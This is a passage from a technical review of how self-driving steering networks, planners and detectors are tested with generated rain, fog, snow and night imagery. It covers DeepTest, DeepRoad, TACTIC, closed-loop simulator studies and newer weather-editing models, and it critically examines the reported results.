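Most of the rain errors were small. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed 99% of them, compared with 69% of the fog errors. The networks also had different weaknesses. At λ = 5, Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors and Chauffeur made 650 of the rain errors.

Tian and colleagues then looked through the 6,339 errors of all kinds that the tool had reported at this setting and judged the steering safe in 130 of them, a false-alarm rate of 2%. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The rate measures only errors in judging the steering, not whether the pictures looked like weather.

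Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, argued that DeepTest's fog and rain do not look realistic. The fog has the same density at every distance, and the rain is a set of lines drawn over a dry scene. When a network fails on such a picture, the picture's flaws may be the cause. Later evidence supports this criticism of filters in general. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, edited 40 clear-day road photographs, and the best generative model's pictures passed as realistic about 3.6 times as often as those of the best rule-based tool.

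DeepRoad replaced the filters with UNIT, the translation network that gives one output for each input. Its developers trained UNIT on sunny Udacity frames and on 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. They removed by hand any frames that showed windscreen wipers, which could have spoiled the generated pictures. (Translators have since improved: Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, present one for whole driving videos that generates both wipers and tyre splashes.)

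The next table gives the number of frames on which each network's angle changed by more than the bound.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd because all 5,279 errors are larger than 40 degrees, with none between 10 and 40. If the angles follow the convention in *DeepTest*, where the wheels turn at most 25 degrees either way, each error is a swing from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other.

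Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does worst because, unlike Chauffeur, it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, rather than by the picture itself. UNIT translates every frame separately, so a patch of wet road may brighten or fade between frames although nothing has moved, and the flicker would appear as motion in Autumn's input. Drops and reflections move in real rain too, but real rain doesn't have this defect, so Autumn's count may be a poor measure of how it would steer in real rain.

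Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The generator may lose a tree or a car during translation, which undermines the relation. They also expect a more complex network with enough training data to make far fewer errors.

### A check that turns rain away

DeepRoad's second part is meant to run in the car and reject images too unlike the training data. It uses VGGNet, an image classification network, to extract content and texture features from each image. It then compresses these to three numbers and averages the distances to the nearest 100 of 600 sampled training images. With the threshold for this average set at 2.5, it rejected all of the real rain frames, 85% of the real snow frames and 21% of the sunny ones.

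A car with this check would have handed control back to its driver as soon as heavy rain began, so steering errors in rain would matter less than the handover itself. The check also rejected one sunny frame in five, which would be a serious nuisance.

Zhang and colleagues tried the check only on real photographs, to be sure the inputs were authentic. They could also have used the same features as a rough test of their translations. If the features of the generated rain frames had been close to those of real rain frames, the steering errors would be more credible. Otherwise, the errors might be responses to a kind of image that no camera produces.

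### Searching for the worst rain

UNIT in effect produces a single rain condition, chosen without regard to the steering network. TACTIC, which Li and colleagues presented in 2021, instead uses MUNIT, in which a style vector determines which version of the rain appears. TACTIC searches for one vector that worsens the network's steering across a set of 5,614 Udacity frames. Li and colleagues trained a separate MUNIT model for each of five targets: night, sunshine, rain, snow by day and snow by night.

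The search gives each style vector s a fitness score:

F(s) = C(s) + D(s) / (D(s) + 1)

D(s) is the average change in steering angle over all the frames. This part of the score is D(s) / (D(s) + 1), which stays below 1. An average change of 1 gives 0.5, a change of 9 gives 0.9 and a change of 19 gives 0.95, so the search gains little from making large changes larger.

Li and colleagues include C(s), which uses a measure called neuron coverage, so that the search does not keep finding the same type of error. Over the training data, the output of each neuron in the steering network stays within a range. In the version of TACTIC used for the main results, C(s) is the share of the still unvisited regions above and below those ranges that the new pictures reach. However, a style scores well if it drives neurons outside their training ranges, and a smeared road can do this as well as a rainy one.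 Half of the fitness function therefore favours pictures unlike the training data, regardless of why they differ.

The search method is a (1+1) evolution strategy, which keeps one candidate at a time:

1. Draw a style vector at random.
2. Change it slightly to make a second one.
3. Translate all the frames with the new vector, run the steering network and compute the fitness.
4. Keep whichever vector scores higher, and return to step 2.
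5. Stop after 100 changes in a row without an improvement.

One search takes about 15 hours. TACTIC repeats it until it has four "critical" styles for each type of weather, because further styles added little coverage. Applying four styles to 5,614 frames gives 22,456 test scenes.

The main results are for Dave-orig, a public implementation of DAVE-2, the steering network that NVIDIA described in 2016. In rain, the four critical styles changed the steering angle by more than 10 degrees in about 9,795 scenes (44%), while four random styles did so in 1,485 (7%). The critical styles changed it by more than 40 degrees in 688 scenes, and the random styles did so in none.

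Li and colleagues also ran a stronger control, a random search that uses the same fitness score and stopping rule but samples styles at random instead of improving the best one so far. This separates the benefit of a guided search from the benefit of making many attempts. The tests of ITA on vision-language models did not separate the two. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Target weather | Over 10°: random styles | Over 10°: random search | Over 10°: evolution strategy | Over 40°: random search | Over 40°: evolution strategy |
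|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 13% | 71% | 83% | 9 scenes | 4,304 scenes |
| Sunshine | 6% | 6% | 12% | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 7% | 16% | 44% | 0 | 688 |
| Snow by day | 16% | 43% | 60% | 14 | 210 |
| Snow by night | 33% | 86% | 93% | 4,967 | 12,075 |

At night and in snow, picking the worst of many random styles accounts for most of the rise at the 10-degree bound. Harmful styles must be fairly easy to find, so the network is broadly weak in those conditions. In rain, random search reaches only 16%, and most of the damage comes from improving a style step by step.

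The sunshine row is an accidental control, because the Udacity frames are already sunny and translating them into sunshine should change the weather very little. Yet random sunshine styles moved the steering angle by more than 10 degrees in 5.8% of scenes, compared with 6.6% for random rain styles. Most of the errors under random rain may therefore come from having a generator redraw the frame. The comparison is imperfect, because the generated sunshine imitates YouTube footage from other roads and cameras. Random night and snow styles caused errors of this size in a much larger share of scenes than sunshine did.

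DeepRoad's rain had an effect similar to that of random styles, changing Dave-orig's steering angle by more than 10 degrees in 487 of the same 5,614 frames (9%). A single critical style did so in 3,036 frames on average (54%). The table gives 44% for an average over the same kind of style. The two figures should match, so differences of about ten points between TACTIC's results deserve little weight.

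### Did the harmful styles still look like rain?

The answer depends on how far the search moved from the styles MUNIT was trained on. TACTIC samples only the first style in each search and produces the rest through repeated small changes. The paper's description of the method gives no limit on how far these changes can move a style.

Random search found no rainy scenes that changed the steering angle by more than 40 degrees, while the evolution strategy found 688. If random search samples styles the way TACTIC samples its starting points, it stays within the range that MUNIT trained on. The evolution strategy may have left that range, or the most harmful styles may occupy a small part of it that random sampling almost never hits.

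Anyone with the critical styles could find out which by measuring their lengths. A vector of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length of about √n, and rarely strays far from it when n is even moderately large. A critical style two or three times as long would lie outside the range the generator has learned. Li and colleagues do not report the lengths. A search that rejected longer vectors would show how many of the 9,795 errors remain when the rain stays within that range.

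Li and colleagues tested realism with 34 participants, 22 of them students and 12 from industry. The participants saw 80 pairs of pictures, each with one real and one generated driving scene, and chose the more realistic scene or answered "both" or "neither". Four methods each supplied 20 of the generated scenes. By the researchers' count, people could not tell the generated scene from the real one in 44% of TACTIC's pairs and 41% of DeepRoad's. They judged the real scene more realistic in 94% of pairs for DeepTest's filters and 86% for PreScan, a driving simulator.

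This is good evidence that translation networks produce more convincing weather than filters did in 2017, but much weaker evidence about the critical styles. Li and colleagues describe the rated pictures as scenes that TACTIC generated, but don't say which styles produced them or how much harm those styles did. If the styles were mild or random, the study measured the realism of MUNIT and not the effect of the search. The near tie with DeepRoad, which has no search, is consistent with the pictures coming from either those styles or critical ones. With twenty pictures, there are also only about four for each type of weather.

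Participants also named the weather in each generated picture, which tests whether the weather is recognizable. Neither task had them compare a translated frame with its original, so the study did not check whether the road still bent the same way or whether a parked car had vanished. The metamorphic relation depends on such details staying the same. A more useful study would show people the original and the critical version side by side and ask them to mark where they would steer in each.

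### What an error on a 2016 network is worth now

DAVE-2 and its relatives are small networks that turn images from one front camera into a steering angle. The Udacity training set has 33,805 frames, all of which *DeepRoad* lists as sunny. A network trained only on sunny roads has never seen rain, so its failures in rain are unsurprising. TACTIC shows that a search can find generated weather far more harmful to such a network than typical generated weather, but not how often a network trained on rain would fail.

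The size of the bound also limits what the counts mean. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) tested PilotNet, a network of the same family, in a simulator, where the correct angle is known. Its errors reached about 10 degrees on bends in heavy rain and stayed within 5 degrees in light rain. An error of 5 degrees would pass every bound in *DeepRoad* and TACTIC, but in light rain the network tended to turn too little, and a car that keeps doing so on a bend leaves the road. Counting frames does not distinguish such a lasting error from a single jump of 12 degrees that the next frame corrects, which may do no harm. When a DAVE-2 network drove by itself in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), its success rate fell from 64% in clear conditions to 42% in rain, 14% in fog and 5% in the dark.

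*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025), one of TACTIC's successors, tries to connect errors on single frames with crashes. It used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to redraw frames from a simulator, then measured whether a broken relation predicted a crash. The network was again DAVE-2. The generated snow partly hides the road, but the relation still requires nearly the same output. The method flagged 141 of 196 crashes (72%) and raised 72 false alarms in 480 cases without a crash (15%). The baseline, DeepRoad, flagged 44 crashes (22%) and raised 250 false alarms in 3,901 cases (6%).

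They report that 66% of the snow relation's alarms preceded a crash (its precision), against 15% for DeepRoad. This comparison is unfair to DeepRoad, which was tested on eight times as many cases without a crash. With its false-alarm rate of 15%, the snow relation would have raised about 585 false alarms in DeepRoad's 3,901 crash-free cases, and its precision would have been about 19%. The snow relation does catch far more crashes than DeepRoad, but its false-alarm rate is more than twice as high.

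The snow itself seems to contribute little. Another relation, which changes the background slightly and adds no snow, flagged 137 crashes with a false-alarm rate of 16%. A network that is about to crash may be so unstable that almost any redrawing of the image changes its output. The snow relation would then be useful as a warning signal, but not as a measure of how well the network handles snow.

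Diffusion models also make such tests easy to produce in bulk. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) turned 796 frames from a small robot into more than 350,000 with bad weather and camera faults. A language model wrote the descriptions and set how strongly the generator should redraw each frame. That setting matters for the relation because a generator that redraws more of the frame is more able to move the lane. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique kept it low, at 0.2.

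### A modern planner in generated rain

Current end-to-end driving models plan a path several seconds ahead instead of predicting a single steering angle. In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, which researchers at the self-driving company Waymo had built on a vision-language model. They used a diffusion model to generate short videos from a road map, the positions of other road users, the angle of the sun and the weather. This let them show the planner the same traffic in different light and weather. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the car actually took over the next five seconds.

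They also replaced the fixed bound ε with a statistical test. The planner produces ten paths for the real video and ten for the generated one, and the test checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. If real and generated videos had the same effect on the planner, about 95% of scenes would pass.

| Video | Path error over 5 seconds | Scenes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.755 | – |
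| Generated, same conditions | 0.859 | 69.6% |
| Generated, changed to rain | 0.874 | 69.3% |
| Generated, changed to midnight | 0.876 | 67.7% |
| Generated, without positions of road users | 1.122 | 55.3% |

Regenerating a scene in its own weather raised the error by 0.105, and changing it to rain added only another 0.014. A tester who compared real videos with generated rain would attribute the full 0.119 increase to rain, although 88% of it comes from the generator. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing generated rain with generated dry weather, and conclude that rain makes the planner slightly worse. TACTIC's sunshine row also suggests that generation itself raises the error, in this case for a network from 2016, but Li and colleagues did not use that row as a baseline.

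The small effect of rain does not show that the planner is safe in bad weather. The videos are only 128 by 128 pixels, which is too coarse to show most raindrops, and rain is either on or off. Nobody searched for the rain that harms this planner most. The test also assumes that the car should take the same path in all weather, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a planner gets no credit for slowing down.

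Planners also receive the car's recent speed and position, so they may be able to plan without the camera. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the camera input barely changed the usual path errors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. A planner that ignores the camera would pass almost any weather test, much like the network that always steers straight ahead. The Waymo planner's error rose sharply when the generator no longer had the positions of other road users, so that planner does depend on its camera input. Results for other planners vary widely. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives average path errors under a synthetic snow effect of 1.18 metres and 7.69 metres for the planners UniAD and ST-P3, respectively, though some of that gap may also exist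 in clear weather.

### Detectors, where the answer is already known

Tests of object detectors don't need a metamorphic relation, because people have already drawn a box round every vehicle in the original photograph. Those boxes remain correct if the edit leaves the vehicles unchanged, but generative editors don't always do this. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows an aerial picture in which editing the weather also changed the positions and colours of the cars. A detector that found every car in the edited picture would still lose points when scored against the original boxes.

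In a 2026 study of vehicle detectors, Li and colleagues added weather with explicit formulas instead of a translation network, so the vehicles stayed in place. They ran three detectors on the same 7,481 labelled photographs under 4,201 combinations of five weather controls. YOLO11s reached the required F1 score of 0.65 in 3,007 of these combinations, Faster R-CNN in 2,266 and RT-DETR-L in 489.

Their search also differs from TACTIC's in that it looks for the border between settings where a detector passes and settings where it fails. It therefore tries the settings that should settle the most doubtful cases. For combinations of three weather effects, it found the border accurately enough after testing an average of 69 of 729 settings.

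The borders differ greatly between detectors. When Li and colleagues used one detector's border to predict where another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used that detector's own border. If steering networks differ as much, the worst rain for Dave-orig is a poor predictor of the worst rain for a newer model, and testers have to repeat the search for each network.

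## Generated weather in driving simulators and driving world models

The harm from a wrong steering angle depends on how long it lasts, which frame-by-frame tests do not measure. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second, and its camera takes 20 frames a second. If the front wheels point 12 degrees the wrong way for one frame, the car turns by about 2 degrees and is 40 centimetres off its line a second later, but the following frames leave time to correct that. If the wheels point only 3 degrees the wrong way for two seconds, the car ends up almost 4 metres to one side, in the next lane or off the road.

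In a closed-loop test, the network's steering moves the car, and the simulator draws the next frame from the new position. Small steering errors may cancel out, or they may grow, because once the car has drifted towards the verge, the camera's view may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The tester doesn't need to know the correct steering angle, since a car that hits something or leaves the road has failed the test.

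Generated weather has to meet stricter requirements in a simulated drive than in a single photograph. It must stay consistent between frames, because the network may react to the flicker if a puddle appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. The editing must also be fast, since even a short drive takes thousands of frames. Above all, the editing must not change the shape of the road. The simulator moves the car along the original road, so if an edited frame shows the road bending left, a network that steers correctly for that frame will drive off the original road.

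### Redrawing a simulator's frames

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, put generated conditions into the Udacity driving simulator. The simulator still computes how the car moves, but a generator redraws each camera frame before the steering network receives it. They compared three ways of redrawing:

- Instruction-editing gives the diffusion model InstructPix2Pix a frame and an order such as "change season to autumn". The model may alter any part of the frame.
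- Inpainting keeps the road, which the simulator can mark exactly, and has Stable Diffusion paint everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted frame and removes it again with ControlNet, a model that follows the edges in the original frame. This blends the old road with its new surroundings.

Plain inpainting is the least likely to change the shape of the road, but it keeps the road's original lighting, so a night scene made from a daytime image has an unrealistic, daylit road.

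A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and edited frames so that the filter can catch edits that move the road. The filter then computes a similarity score between 0 and 1, using a metric from *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), and discards any edit that scores below 0.9. It rejected about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined frames and fewer than 1% of the plain inpainted frames.

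Baresi and colleagues checked the filter against people's judgements of whether two frames showed the same road. On 87 of 108 pairs, at least two thirds of the participants agreed with each other. The filter wrongly passed three of these pairs. The study reports this as 3% of the 87, but people judged only 23 pairs to show different roads, so the filter missed 13% of the bad edits. It also rejected 16 edits that people accepted.

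The diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame and edit each frame separately, so consecutive frames can differ sharply. Baresi and colleagues therefore used them only to make training examples. For each condition and method, they trained a CycleGAN, a smaller network, on 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames. The CycleGAN then edited frames during the drive, taking 12.3 milliseconds per frame. A 2,000-step test took 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN, 15.7 minutes without editing, and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models.

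### Six hundred failures

The main experiment covered nine conditions: sunny, summer, afternoon, autumn, desert, winter, dust storm, forest and night. Four lane-keeping networks drove in each condition under each method, for a total of 108 drives. Three of the networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) also appear in the frame-by-frame studies, and the fourth uses a newer design, the vision transformer. The table shows totals of the published counts of collisions and lane departures.

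| Network | Simulator's own conditions | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 7 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 11 | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 5 | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 8 | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 31 | 411 | 97 | 92 |

Baresi and colleagues describe the 600 failures under generated conditions as 20 times the 31 under the simulator's built-in ones. But the simulator has few built-in conditions, so the 31 failures probably come from far fewer than 108 drives, which would make the difference per drive smaller.

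Instruction-editing accounts for 69% of the failures, while each of the two forms of inpainting produced fewer than 100. Raters found the instruction-edited images the least realistic of the three methods, and an autoencoder trained on the networks' training frames showed that they also differed most from those frames. Baresi and colleagues accept that unrealistic images may have misled the networks even though the road had the right shape.

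The editing method also changes which network looks safest. Both methods were used to generate the same nine conditions, but the vision transformer had the fewest failures under instruction-editing and the most under refined inpainting, while DAVE-2's failures fell from 107 to 4.

The sunny, summer and afternoon scenes are the closest to a control, because they resemble the training data. They still produced 69 failures in 36 drives, 35 of them under instruction-editing. As with TACTIC's generated sunshine, some of the failures seem to come from redrawing the frame itself. Testing with a CycleGAN trained to reproduce the simulator's frames unchanged would measure that effect directly.

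Flicker is less likely to have caused the three older networks' failures. Bad flicker should have made their steering jerkier than in normal driving, but under instruction-editing it became smoother. The vision transformer's steering, however, became much more abrupt in the least familiar scenes, so flicker may have contributed to its failures.

The realism ratings and the filter check used images from the diffusion models, but the networks drove on the CycleGAN's imitations of those images, which may be better or worse than the originals.

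### Slippery roads and red lights

Baresi and colleagues left generated rain and snow out of the experiment because these change a tyre's grip as well as the view. A driver who takes the same line at the same speed on ice may slide off the road, but editing the camera frames does not make the simulated road slippery. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the largest closed-loop result with generated conditions does not cover generated rain. A simulator could lower the grip to match the picture, although someone would have to decide how slippery each generated road is.

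They also ran a smaller test in CARLA, a more detailed urban simulator, with a driving system called InterFuser. It uses three cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In ten scenarios without editing, InterFuser committed no infractions. Across the nine generated conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. If each scenario ran once per condition, there were 90 edited drives and only 10 unedited ones, so some of these failures might also have occurred if there had been more unedited drives.

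The red-light result needs another check. The filter compares the positions of the traffic lights in the two frames but not their colours, so it would accept a frame in which the generator had made a red light look green. A car that drove through that light would be responding correctly to what it saw. The test also kept the clear-air lidar data, whereas a real dust storm would scatter the laser pulses.

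When Baresi and colleagues trained the lane-keeping networks further on a mix of original and generated frames, failures under the simulator's built-in conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. The simulator rendered those test conditions itself, so the improvement cannot come only from the networks adapting to the generator's artefacts.

### Searching for hard scenes, then making them look real

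*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) combines the simulator AirSim with a generator to test single images instead of whole drives. Its system, DESIGNATE, tests a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. DESIGNATE searches over the position and orientation of the car carrying the camera, not over the weather.

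For each position, AirSim supplies a map of the correct labels. Pix2PixHD, a generator trained on pairs of such maps and photographs from European cities, turns the map into a realistic street scene. The segmentation network labels that scene, and DESIGNATE compares those labels with AirSim's map. The search favours scenes where the network identifies cars poorly and scenes that differ from those already found. It produces 12 candidates in each of 100 generations.

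The score for cars is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the network and the correct map mark as car, divided by the area that either marks as car. A perfect score is 1. Attaoui and colleagues then retrained the network on its original 2,975 photographs plus up to 900 generated images and tested it on 500 real photographs.

| Source of the images | Median car IoU on those images | Median car IoU on real photographs after retraining |
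|---|---|---|
| Search with translation (DESIGNATE) | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Search on plain simulator images | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Random scenes with translation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| TACTIC's generated weather | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Original photographs, longer training | – | 0.84 |

The network scored 0.82 on the real photographs before retraining. Retraining it on scenes found by search without translation raised the score to 0.86, and retraining it on translated random scenes raised it to 0.85. DESIGNATE, which combines search and translation, raised it to 0.90. This gain is good evidence that many of the generated scenes were useful, but it was measured only on photographs of fair-weather streets.

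On a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the network did not label a single car pixel correctly. The generator may have caused some of these failures. In a related test, Attaoui and colleagues observed that distant cars disappear when the generator draws the scene. DESIGNATE discards an image if the network did clearly better on the simulator's version, because a car has probably gone missing. But if the network did badly on both versions, DESIGNATE keeps the image even if the car is missing.

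In a second case study, which used a cruder simulator of the surface of Mars, searching without translation gave the lowest median score, 0.32, compared with 0.49 with translation. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the lower score to unrealistic simulator images, which cause errors that a real rover would not make.

### When the generated rain erased the cars

TACTIC's optimised weather did not always preserve labels in this comparison. Attaoui and colleagues applied its five kinds of weather to 220 real street photographs. The median car IoU stayed between 80% and 90% at night, in sunshine and in snow by night, but fell to 10% in rain and in snow by day, where the images showed no recognisable cars. The original labels still marked the cars, so the network lost points for failing to find cars that were no longer visible.

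Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the network cannot detect cars in rain. The result confirms that a search through MUNIT's style vectors can select ones that damage the scene. It does not prove that TACTIC's rain also damaged the roads in the earlier steering tests, which used different photographs and networks.

The overall median of 0.82 for TACTIC apparently leaves out most of these images. If they were included, two of the five weather types should put about 40% of the scores below 0.4, but in the published distribution 95% are above 0.69. If the retraining set did include images with erased cars, the network learned from them to mark cars where none were visible, which may be one reason TACTIC's images helped so little.

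### Can a translator hide faults as well?

Translation could also make a test too easy. Driving networks learn mostly from photographs, so a network may fail in simulation only because the simulator's images look different. Translating those images to look like photographs removes such false alarms, but it might also smooth away a detail that makes the scene difficult.

In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, Amini and Nejati (2024) looked for this effect in lane keeping and object detection. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer and their own translator, SAEVAE. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), SAEVAE rebuilds the simulator image with one autoencoder and uses another to measure how closely the result resembles real data.

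All three translators considerably reduced the loss of accuracy from testing on simulator images, and SAEVAE reduced it most. The translated images were no worse as tests by the study's measures of diversity, coverage and ability to reveal faults. Translation also made frame-by-frame results agree better with results from the simulator, which is useful because frame-by-frame tests need far fewer resources.

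Amini and Nejati used translators to make images more like the networks' training data. Adding fog or night usually makes images less like that data, so a translator that is harmless when used their way may still create false failures when used to add fog or night.

### Taking a scene apart before changing the weather

Recent weather-editing systems try to preserve the scene by estimating its components. *IntrinsicWeather* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the division of an image into reflectance and shading. Its first network estimates five maps from a photograph. Four describe the colour, roughness, metal content and orientation of the surfaces, and the fifth represents the lighting and weather effects. A second network, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5, redraws the scene from the surface maps and a prompt such as "a rainy day".

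To control the strength of the weather, the system subtracts the embedding of a prompt for the old weather from that of a prompt for the new, multiplies the difference by a number α and adds the result to the embedding of a neutral prompt. As α rises, the road gets wetter or the snow spreads from the verges across the carriageway. A search could vary α, but α has no physical unit, so the value at which a vision system fails cannot be converted into millimetres of rain per hour.

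On rendered test scenes, where the correct maps are known, the estimate of surface colour had a PSNR of 28.0 decibels, against 11.9 for the best competing method. PSNR measures how close two images are, and this gap means the average squared error was about 40 times smaller. The system had an advantage because the test scenes come from the same rendered collection as much of its training data.

For edited photographs, Zhu and colleagues used features from the network DINO to compare each image's structure before and after the edit. A higher score means the edit preserved more of the structure. IntrinsicWeather scored 73.6, InstructPix2Pix scored 22.4, and Flux-Kontext, a general image editor, scored 85.5. However, Flux-Kontext often failed to change the weather, and an editor that changed nothing would get a perfect score. Baresi and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix for instruction-editing,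 and its low score is consistent with the many edits their filter rejected.

IntrinsicWeather edits single images, so consecutive frames may not match. To supply frames for a closed-loop test, it would need a video model or something like the distillation step of Baresi and colleagues.

### Editing the geometry and light of a driving video

*AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes similar maps, including depth, for every frame of a driving video. It uses lidar measurements to scale the depth to metres, then edits the video in two passes.

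The geometry pass changes the surfaces. Snow builds up only on surfaces that face upwards. Puddles darken and smooth the road, with ripples where drops land. Falling drops move at measured terminal speeds and disappear behind nearer objects.

The light pass then computes how the changed surfaces look. It treats street lamps and headlights as spotlights with positions in space, and it thickens fog with distance, leaving halos around lamps. Because it relights the whole scene, it can also remove the hard shadows of a sunny day, which made earlier synthetic fog look wrong. A diffusion model then adds the texture of real camera footage. It starts from the rendered video with some noise added and follows the video's edges, which limits how much new content it can add.

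Liu and colleagues edited 120 videos from the Waymo Open Dataset into rain, snow, fog and night, then ran a detector on the results and compared its vehicle boxes with those measured by lidar. The overlap (IoU) was 0.915 for AutoWeather4D and 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a general video model from NVIDIA. That difference is too small to favour either. A low IoU may also mean either that the editor moved the car or that fog correctly hides it. The gap was wider for the similarity of each vehicle's appearance before and after the edit, at 0.871 for AutoWeather4D and 0.837 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5.

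The explicit passes let a tester raise the fog density in small steps or switch off a single lamp. Liu and colleagues suggest using this to find where perception systems fail, but leave such tests to future work. They also note that the system handles splashes from vehicles poorly.

### Rewarding a model for leaving the road users alone

RealWeather, the video translator by Ning and colleagues, learns splashes and other effects from footage of real bad weather instead of computing them. The developers have no matching clear-weather videos, so they make them. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame of a real rainy video, and a video model applies that look to the remaining frames. RealWeather then trains in the opposite direction, with the artificial clear video as input and the real rainy video as the target, so it always learns to imitate real weather, even when the input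 is imperfect.

Artificial clear videos lack some features of real ones, such as glare from the sun, which an early version of RealWeather mistook for precipitation. The developers then trained the model to remove weather as well, used it to make better clear videos, and trained on those. In all, they used 7,000 videos of bad weather and 1,000 of clear weather.

A final stage trains the model with reinforcement learning on videos it generates. The segmentation model SAM3 labels lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and output videos. The reward is a weighted sum of the intersection over union (IoU) between the input and output masks for each category, so the reward falls if the model moves a lane or deletes a pedestrian.

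Ning and colleagues apply this reward to videos generated without a weather prompt, so the weather tends to stay the same. If the reward compared a clear video with a snowy one, the model might learn to keep lane markings visible where real snow would hide them. The reward therefore trains the model to redraw a scene faithfully in its own weather, and they rely on this carrying over to edits that change the weather. They alternate the rewarded training with ordinary training on weather pairs so that the model can still generate snow.

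The average IoU rose from 0.54 to 0.69. If the mismatch came entirely from sideways movement, a car 100 pixels wide would be displaced by about 30 pixels at 0.54 and 18 pixels at 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may be correct because the new weather hides an object, but the average doesn't distinguish hidden objects from moved ones. On a measure of structural change, where lower is better, RealWeather scored 0.04 and Cosmos-Transfer2.5 scored 0.02. Ning and colleagues point out that editors that make small changes do well on this measure.

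### Models that respond to steering

AutoWeather4D and RealWeather edit recorded videos, which don't show what the tested car's cameras would capture if it turned left where the original driver went straight. A driving world model can generate that view because it predicts the next frames from earlier ones and the car's actions. GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, is one such model. RealWeather adapts NVIDIA's world model Cosmos-Predict2.5 into a video editor, so it follows an existing recording.

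Baresi and colleagues argue against using world models for closed-loop tests. These models learn how cars move from recorded driving, which contains hardly any crashes, so they have little basis for predicting what happens when a car hits something or leaves the road, and may generate false collisions. A physics simulator avoids this problem, but its images look less like photographs. The objection dates from 2024 and refers to earlier models such as GAIA-1 and DriveGAN, but a developer would still need to show that generated crashes happen when real ones would. Measuring how well vehicles keep their shape does not test this.

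### Sampling weather or searching for it

None of these closed-loop tests or video editors searches for harmful weather. Baresi and colleagues chose nine weather conditions before the networks drove in them. DESIGNATE searches for difficult camera positions instead, and the three newer editors produce whatever weather a user requests. The reported failures and fidelity scores therefore apply to weather that people chose.

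Distillation takes a lot of GPU time, which helps to explain the gap. Training 36 CycleGANs took Baresi and colleagues more than 150 GPU hours, or over four hours for each condition. A search that tried 4,000 conditions, as ITA does for one photograph, would need a new CycleGAN and a 16-minute drive for each, and would take about two years on one GPU. A single generator with an adjustable condition, such as MUNIT's style vector or AutoWeather4D's fog density, would avoid training a new model for each condition. The drives would still take about 44 days, unless the search stopped each one at the first failure or used a trained model to predict which conditions were worth driving in.

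## How realism is judged by image scores, language models and people

A search over light or weather can generate thousands of versions of one photograph, far more than people can inspect. Researchers therefore use automatic scores to estimate how natural the images look, and some now use a language model. Errors in these judgements matter most when a search has chosen the light or weather. If the search also tries to keep the score good, it may settle on images that score well but look unnatural.

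### What the scores compute

NIQE works on a greyscale copy of the image. It subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In sharp photographs, these values follow a bell-shaped distribution, which noise, blur and compression distort. NIQE describes the distribution with 36 numbers and measures how far they are from the numbers for a collection of good photographs. BRISQUE starts from similar numbers.

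FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of features. FID summarises each collection by the mean m and covariance C of its features, and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

FID is zero when the two collections have the same mean and covariance. One badly lit image among a thousand barely changes the score, so FID cannot be used to reject single images.

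LPIPS adds up the squared differences between the network features of an edited image and its original at several layers.

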